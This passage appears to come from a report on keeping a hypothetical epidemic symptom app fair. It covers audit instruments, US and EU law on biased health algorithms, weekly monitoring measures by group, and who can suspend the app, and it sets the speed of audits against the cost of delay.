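A corrected model can become unfair again in a new hospital or a new wave, so someone has to keep checking it and have the authority to act on the results. This work is easy to neglect when the developer, the hospital and the ministry can each assume that another of them is doing it. For the hypothetical symptom app, the duties could fall as follows:

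- The developer documents the data, including who is missing from them and how well the label captures illness in each group.
- The buyer demands error rates for each group, at the threshold it plans to use, before it pays.
- The health authority publishes an impact assessment, which explains whom the tool could harm, what the authority will do about it and how people without the app will get help.
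- An independent inspector can examine the tool and its records, and can stop it.

When a ministry orders its own app, it is both buyer and health authority, so the inspector should answer to parliament or a regulator rather than to the minister who launched the app.

A pilot in Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, shows why an inspector needs the records. The pilot uses AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on medical AI, describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials, but did not tell the public. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review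 raised the figure to 84%, which means reviewers approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 ÷ 38). The published figures are not broken down by patient group, so they cannot show whether the errors affected some groups more than others.

### Four instruments compared

An international group published the STANDING Together recommendations in December 2024. The group recommends that whoever releases a health dataset describe which groups it includes and leaves out, and that whoever uses it test how the gaps affect the tool. In an algorithmic impact assessment, a team writes down the possible harms of a system before it is in use. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute designed one for the NHS to try with developers who wanted access to a national collection of medical images.

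Biondi, Filippetti and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Digital Health Equity Audits in Preventing Harmful Infodemiology*, adapt a type of audit that British health services have used since the 2000s to compare each group's share of resources with its needs. The newest instrument, in Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026), is a checklist for hospital leaders to complete before they buy a tool, with sample contract clauses.

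| Instrument | What it requires | Who checks | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together | A description of the dataset's coverage and gaps, and tests of their effect | Nobody, unless a buyer, funder or journal insists | Agreement among experts |
| NHS impact assessment | A written account of possible harms, discussed with patients and then published | The committee that grants access to the data | A trial of the process, but apparently no published evidence of fairer tools |
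| Digital health equity audit | A six-phase cycle, from forming a team to measuring results by group | The organisation's own team, including community members | None yet; it is a proposal |
| Runquist's checklist | An equity audit before purchase, backed by the contract | The health system's leaders | None yet; it builds on existing frameworks |

With so little evidence on outcomes, the main practical difference between the instruments is what happens to a developer who ignores them. The NHS assessment could influence developers because they needed the images. A buyer can get similar influence by controlling payment. For example, a ministry spending £2 million could hold back £400,000 until the developer supplies results by group, and require new results with every update. Documentation alone would not stop a developer from accurately recording that few of its users are Black and releasing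 the app anyway.

The equity audit can find problems outside the model, which a subgroup audit would miss. In an example from Biondi and colleagues, older people use a video consultation service less than others. The team traces this to poor digital skills, expensive broadband and clinicians who assume that older patients are not interested. It then favours training at centres for older people over handing out tablets without support, and tracks completed appointments by age. However, completing all six phases could take longer than a wave of infection. Equity audits also depend on institutions that last, and British health services neglected these audits after repeated reorganisations.

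Small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients may lack the staff for a full review, so Runquist includes a tiered approach for them. The evidence behind the checklist mostly concerns bias against Black patients, and Runquist acknowledges gaps for other groups. A buyer concerned about disability or caste would need to add its own questions.

### How rarely researchers check

Evidence from the Netherlands suggests that checks for bias are uncommon in public-health research. Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025), in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, reviewed 35 Dutch studies published between 2021 and early 2025 that trained a model. They developed a ten-question tool, RABAT (Risk of Algorithmic Bias Assessment Tool), which scores each answer from 0 (absent) to 3 (extensive).

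Of the 35 studies, 31 did not mention fairness and the other four barely did. Twenty did not identify any group at risk, and none reported its model's errors by group. Most teams could explain how they had chosen their data, and the average score for describing sampling and missing data was 1.64, compared with 0.06 for fairness.

Only two of the 35 models were in use, so the review describes how researchers work rather than harm to patients. The sample came from the first 100 results of each of two Google Scholar searches. Some teams may also have checked for bias without reporting it. Altamirano and colleagues have not yet tested RABAT outside this setting.

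A later survey of 73 researchers at Dutch institutions, *From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026), gives some support to that last possibility. About two thirds said they assessed bias through sensitivity analyses, and 53% said they examined demographic variables, but only 14% used formal fairness metrics and 11% used external review. Once a model was running, 81% did little or no monitoring of its fairness. People interested in fairness were probably more likely to respond, so the true rates of checking may be lower.

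Most respondents (84%) would accept a small or moderate loss of accuracy to make a model fairer, so unwillingness does not seem to be the main obstacle. Half said their organisation had no training on fairness, and no respondent had learned about it from internal training. Government respondents paid the least attention to defining fairness in their projects, which is a concern because governments order many epidemic tools.

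### American law

The main American rule on biased decision tools originated in the pandemic. According to National Law Review, the Office for Civil Rights in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) learned of possible bias in AI that states used in their crisis standards of care, the rules for rationing treatment. In 2024 the office issued a rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes. The rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include both software and paper scoring charts.

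Health organisations covered by the rule must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure any of those characteristics, then reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The deadline was 1 May 2025. A kidney formula with a race adjustment clearly falls under this duty. A score built only from postcodes and past medical bills might not, even if it ranked Black patients too low. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to it.

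Section 1557 covers the federal insurance marketplace and programmes that HHS funds or runs, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* explains. It does not cover a symptom app that a company offers directly to the public without HHS money. The provision on decision tools may not cover contact-tracing alerts or maps for choosing test sites, because they do not support a clinical decision about a patient. A health department with HHS funding still must not discriminate when it uses them.

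The Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints under section 1557, according to Leavitt Group's *HHS FAQs on Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Final Rule*. But shortly before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that new policy priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made it unclear how HHS would enforce the rule.

In 2026, HHS issued a rule that eliminates disparate impact as a test of discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). A policy has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a group, even unintentionally. Most algorithmic bias is of this kind. For example, the care-management algorithm disadvantaged Black patients although its developers set out only to predict cost. The provision on decision tools remains, but section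 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is uncertain how far HHS would now pursue a tool that unintentionally harms a racial group.

In June 2026 HHS announced that it would not enforce the gender identity provisions of the section 1557 rule, which a federal court had struck down, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. A month earlier, HHS (2026) had given the organisations it funds another year to meet accessibility standards for websites and mobile apps. Blind users may therefore wait longer for an app that works with a screen reader.

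The US is also about to cut its transparency rules for decision-support software. Since January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its funding, training data, intended patients, known risks and monitoring plan, and the software's developers have had to manage the tool's risks. In October 2026 ONC, the office in charge of certification, removed both requirements. Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December as the effective date, so they still formally apply in early December.

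ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), aims to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. It cuts 14 of the 60 certification criteria and should save about $1.5 billion (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, but a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety.

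ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. But many decision tools in health records are outside FDA review, and a hospital that doesn't know what data a tool uses will struggle to check it for discrimination. Hospitals that want the 31 items will now have to require them by contract, which is harder for small hospitals with little bargaining power. The requirement never covered stand-alone phone apps, because it applied only to certified health-record software.

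### European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives developers more of the work. The developer of a high-risk system must examine its training data for bias, design the system so that a person can intervene or stop it, and monitor it after release. Where appropriate, the instructions must state how well the system performs for particular groups. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it, and must suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

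Under the EU AI Act, an AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess, or if its purpose is on a list in the Act. The list includes triage of emergency patients and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for health care. Before using a tool with a listed purpose, a public body must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. It does not have to do this for a tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, which will exempt many diagnostic apps.

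The Act originally applied these duties to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A buyer should check the dates in the current text of the Act, or write the duties into the contract so that the dates matter less.

Several epidemic tools probably fall outside the high-risk rules. A contact-tracing app that applies a fixed rule to Bluetooth signals may not count as AI. A model that uses phone data to choose test sites is not a medical device and does not decide whether an individual is eligible for care. A general chatbot usually falls outside the medical device rules if its maker does not intend it for medical use, even though many people ask it about their symptoms. Altamirano and colleagues add that the Act's coverage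 of public health is limited and that it does not require researchers in the field to report bias.

### What to measure each week

A ministry needs its own monitoring plan wherever the law doesn't require monitoring, has been delayed or isn't enforced. The first difficulty is that when an app's results determine who gets a test, they also determine which infections its operators find out about. Suppose a group has 10,000 users, 500 of them infected, and the app flags 400 of the infected users and 950 of the others. If only flagged users get a test, the app will have flagged every known infection, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100% when it is actually 80%.

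To estimate how many infections the app missed, the ministry has to offer tests to a random sample of the 8,650 users whom the app did not flag. If it tests one in ten (865 people), it should find about 10 infections. That would imply about 100 missed infections among all 8,650 and a sensitivity of 80%. With only 10 infections to go on, the true sensitivity could be from about 68% to 89%. Combining four weeks of samples would narrow the range to about 75% to 85%, provided the app's performance stays the same. When tests are scarce, the ministry can use most of them on the groups it is most concerned about.

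The triggers in this plan are only examples, and the ministry should agree on its own before launch.

| Measure for each group | Problem it can reveal | Example trigger for a review |
|---|---|---|
| Active users as a share of the group | People cannot use the app or are deleting it | 10 points below the overall figure |
| Share of symptom checks that users finish | Confusing wording, poor translation or poor accessibility | 10 points below the overall figure |
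| Share of flagged users with a test result within two days | Distant or overloaded test sites | 10 points below the overall figure |
| Infections found among flagged users, compared with the number predicted | The model underestimates the group's risk | 1.5 times as many as predicted |
| Sensitivity, using four weeks of random tests | The model misses more of the group's infections | 10 points below the overall figure |
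| Complaints, and cases where staff overrule the app | Problems nobody expected | One credible report of serious harm |

If the app does not record which group users belong to, the ministry can use voluntary surveys or compare districts.

With so many comparisons, some gaps will appear by chance. Suppose the ministry compares the first four measures across ten groups every week, and each comparison has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing that a group is worse off. On average, this would produce one false alarm a week. Requiring a gap to appear two weeks in a row reduces this to about one false alarm every 40 weeks, if the weeks are independent, but it also lets a real fault continue for an extra week. Reports of serious harm should still trigger an immediate review.

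The results also have to come out quickly. Digital Health Insights describes a proposal from the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, for quarterly plain-language reports on how AI tools perform. Plain language would help, but a wave of infection can rise and fall within three months, so a weekly one-page summary would be more useful during an epidemic.

### Who can suspend the tool, and how users complain

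The inspector should be able to suspend all or part of the app within a day, without the developer's consent. The ministry could overrule the decision but would have to publish its reasons.

Switching off a biased tool could harm the group it already serves poorly if there is no replacement. If a ministry's app finds 250 of a group's 500 infections each week, or 50%, compared with 80% in other groups, switching it off could leave those 250 people without a test, as well as the 250 it already misses. Some people still argue that a biased tool should always be withdrawn at once. Sharma, a speaker at a conference reported by Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), compared such a tool to a contaminated batch of propofol, an anaesthetic, which a hospital would pull immediately. But a hospital can usually get another batch, and a ministry may have no replacement for its app.

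A partial suspension may do less harm. The app could stop giving members of the group low-risk results and offer a test to those with symptoms. If the app can't identify members of the group, it would have to do this for everyone, which would require more tests. The ministry should therefore prepare and pay for a fallback, such as a telephone line staffed by nurses, before launch.

Users should be able to complain in the app, by telephone and at clinics, in every language the app supports and without giving proof of identity. People shut out of the app cannot complain through it, so community organisations should be able to report problems on their behalf. A clinician should read any report of possible harm the same day, and the ministry should publish the number of complaints from each group and the changes it made in response. A group may make few complaints even if the app serves it badly,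 because some people may be afraid to complain. Users should also be told where else they can complain, such as the Office for Civil Rights in the United States or, once the AI Act's rules apply, a national supervisory authority in the EU.

### Whether audits cost too much time

Officials may object that audits slow an emergency response, and delay can do great harm. If infections double every week, they rise by about 35% during a three-day audit and 16-fold during a four-week one, so a full audit before launch would often be a mistake.

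A short first audit can still find many faults, because it needs no data on outcomes. In three days, a team could:

1. examine the label, the training data and any sensor for groups that they are likely to serve badly;
2. test the app on old phones, with a screen reader and in each language, and run paired cases through any chatbot;
3. publish a two-page impact assessment that names the inspector and sets a date for the full audit.

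The date of the full audit depends on how quickly infections accumulate in the smallest group. If the audit needs 199 infected people from that group, as in the earlier calculation, and recruitment at test sites adds 40 a week, it can take place after five weeks. If recruitment adds only five a week, it must wait 40 weeks, and the ministry should recruit more people or state publicly that the app is untested for that group. Permission to use the app should expire on the chosen date unless the audit is complete. EU law similarly lets national authorities temporarily authorise some high-risk AI systems before their assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health.

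An early launch can leave a group with a worse tool for several weeks. Suppose 200 infected members of a group use the app before the full audit, which then shows that the app detects 50% of their infections, compared with 80% in other groups. The app has detected 100 of the group's infections, 60 fewer than it would have at the 80% rate. But if the launch had been delayed by five weeks, the app would have detected none of those 100, and they would have been missed unless those people had got a test anyway.

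This comparison assumes that the app does not discourage anyone from getting tested. If infected people whom the app misses stay away from clinics because of a low score, an early launch could leave the group worse off than having no app. Until the full audit is complete, the app should therefore offer tests to the people it flags without telling anyone else that they are safe.
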